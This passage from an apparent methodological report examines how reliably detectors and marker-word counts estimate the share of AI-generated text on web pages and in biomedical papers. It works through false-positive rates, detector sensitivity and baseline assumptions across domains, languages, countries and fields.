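In August 2026, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The table lists error rates on older pages, which are English-only except in the bilingual row, next to the corrected AI shares. Those shares cover pages in all languages, except in the two language rows.

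| Pages | Human pages flagged, open Pangram | Human pages flagged, Binoculars | Corrected AI share, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 7.9% | 3.8% | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 2.7% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| Long pages | 5.9% | 1.3% | 30.2% |
| Short pages | 3.7% | 6.9% | 15.2% |
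| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% | 20.2% |

In practice the estimate depends mostly on the open Pangram model. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of AI texts on the English benchmarks, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that the Pangram model flagged. In the researchers' own fit, Binoculars does about as well as chance on web pages.

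#### Which differences between pages are real

The gap between .com and .gov is too large to be detector error. The detector's false-positive rates on the two domains differ by less than two points, but their AI shares differ by almost 24. The audit assumes that the detector is equally sensitive on all domain types. Unequal sensitivity could explain the whole gap only if the detector caught five times as large a share of the AI text on .com pages as on .gov pages. Part of the gap comes from the kinds of pages on each domain. It narrowed from 23.6 to 18.9 points when the researchers gave both domains the same mix of languages, lengths and centrality. The 0.3-point difference between .edu and .gov could easily be error.

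The difference by centrality is probably real too. The least central domains had the highest estimated AI use in every version of the statistical model the researchers tried. The open model wrongly flags more pages on the most central domains, so raw flags would understate the gap.

The difference by page length is less certain. In the audit, long pages have twice the AI share of short ones, but detectors catch less AI text on short pages, and the audit uses the same sensitivity for every length. If the open model caught half as large a share of AI text on short pages as on long ones, that could explain the whole difference.

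The estimate for bilingual pages is the least certain, because most of its correction comes from subtracting the open model's many false positives. In August 2026, the estimated AI share of bilingual pages was 3.2 points higher than that of pages without English. A three-point rise in the false-positive rate on bilingual pages since the control period would be enough to eliminate this difference.

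#### English and other languages

The audit estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages without any English contained AI text. On benchmarks, the open model caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. If a fifth of the pages in each group were AI-generated, it would detect AI text on about 14% of the English pages and 7% of the others, so AI text would seem twice as common in English.

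Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same non-English texts and about 87% of the English ones. If both groups had equal amounts of AI text, English would seem to have only about 1.2 times as much. Pangram 4 is a commercial detector and was too expensive to run on five million pages, so the researchers used it only to check the other detectors.

The correction is meant to remove this distortion, but it depends on the detector's sensitivity on 2026 web pages, which nobody has measured. The non-English benchmark contains text by 2023 models in eight languages, and more than half of the sampled non-English pages are in languages that none of the researchers' validation sets cover. The statistical model starts from the benchmark's sensitivity of 36% and allows one shift after the control period, which raises the sensitivity to about 55%. The next table shows how the estimate for non-English pages would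 change with other sensitivities, ignoring false positives, which were rare on these pages.

| Share of AI pages caught | Estimated AI share of non-English pages |
|---|---|
| 71% (Pangram 4's benchmark result) | 13% |
| 55% (the fitted value) | 17% |
| 36% (the open model's benchmark result) | 26% |
| 29% | 33%, the same as English |

English therefore stays ahead even if the open model does no better on the web than on the benchmark. The lead would disappear if the model caught only about 29% of AI pages in other languages. That is possible, because detectors often miss text from newer models and the benchmark contains none. The researchers could have narrowed this down by having 2026 models write pages in the most common languages in their sample. Without that test, it is likely that English pages contain more AI text, but the evidence that they contain twice as much is weak.

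#### How firm the 24% is

The published interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate depends on how much the researchers let the detectors' error rates change after 2021. With a single shift, their estimates ranged from 22.3% to 24.2%, depending on the other settings. With no change, the estimate was 27.7%. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let the error rates drift gradually from snapshot to snapshot and got estimates from 9% to 22%. The pilot data fitted the single shift and the gradual drift about equally well, because a rise in flags can come from more AI text or from more false positives.

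The evidence on human style is the best reason to doubt the low estimate, that 10% of English-only pages are AI-written instead of 33%. The open model would have to flag at least a fifth of human-written pages for that estimate to be right, up from 4.5% before 2022. In the arXiv simulation, the false-positive rate didn't quite double in ten years.

### Countries and fields in scientific papers

Claims that scientists in some countries use AI more than others are often based on word counts instead of detectors, but word counts have the same problems. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) used the excess frequency of certain words to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The figure was about 20% for some countries and fields, and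 about 40% for some combinations of the two.

These estimates are lower bounds, and some may be further below the true share than others. A newer method from the same research group, applied to open-access biomedical papers, puts the AI-assisted share of 2024 abstracts at 31%, so the older method detected a little under half of that share. If the older method detected 44% of AI-assisted abstracts in one country and 65% in another, and both had a true share of 31%, its estimates would be about 14% and 20%. A difference of that size could therefore be entirely measurement error. But the groups with estimates of 40% must have a true share of at least 40%, above the 31% average, unless people there started using the marker words without AI.

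Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, describe the newer method. They count the papers that contain at least one word from a list of markers, and project each country's share forward from its trend in 2018–2022. The AI-assisted share is then

AI-assisted share = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

This is the usual correction with the sensitivity set to 100%, on the assumption that nearly every AI-assisted paper contains a marker word. The formula gives these results for whole papers, by the first author's country. The expected shares are calculated backward from the published estimates.

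| Country | Papers with a marker word, 2022 | 2025, expected | 2025, observed | Estimated AI-assisted share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72% | 73% | 96% | 85% |
| China | 75% | 83% | 97% | 82% |
| Japan | 68% | 69% | 86% | 55% |
| United States | 93% | 95% | 97% | 39% |
| United Kingdom | 91% | 93% | 95% | 28% |

In 2025 the observed share was 97% for both the United States and China. Their estimates of 39% and 82% differ only because their baselines differ. With a single worldwide baseline of 84%, the estimate would be 81% for both countries and 69% for the United Kingdom. Holzwarth and colleagues were therefore right to use separate baselines, but doing so makes their results depend heavily on the assumption about human style.

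A small drift in the expected share changes the estimate much more for some countries than for others. If the expected share for British authors were 94% instead of 93%, their estimate would fall from 28% to 17%. The same one-point change for Chinese authors would lower their estimate only from 82% to 81%. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that every AI-assisted paper contains a marker word. If only 98% did, the British estimate would rise from 28% to 40% and the Chinese estimate from 82% to 93%.

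Even so, drift can't plausibly explain the gap between China and the United States. The Chinese estimate would fall to 39% only if authors in China who used no AI had gone from using a marker word in 75% of papers in 2022 to 95% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate a similar gap between countries where most people speak English natively (37%) and the rest (72%), with standard errors of two or three points. Smaller differences in the ranking mean little. The estimates for the United Kingdom, Australia and France are 28%, 31% and 33%, with standard errors of 7 to 11 points, and South Korea's lead over China is also within the error.

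One paragraph polished with AI can be enough for a paper to be counted as using AI, and the median paper is over 5,000 words long. The gap therefore doesn't show that authors writing in a second language let models write a larger share of each paper.

#### Fields

A detector can also be more sensitive in one field than in another. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram caught 73.5% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 54.8% in the health sciences. If a fifth of the abstracts in each field were AI-rewritten, Pangram would flag 14.7% in the social sciences and 11.0% in the health sciences, and social scientists would seem to use AI a third more. A gap of that size in an audit therefore doesn't show that one field uses AI more than the other.

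Karr and colleagues found a much larger gap between recent abstracts in theology and chemistry, with 26.6% flagged in theology and 2.1% in chemistry. The clean results on older abstracts rule out false positives as the cause, and a difference in Pangram's sensitivity between the two fields is unlikely to explain the gap. If Pangram caught every AI-assisted abstract in theology but only half of those in chemistry, the true chemistry share would still be only about 4%. The chemistry figure probably comes from two flagged abstracts, though, so the exact ratio is uncertain.
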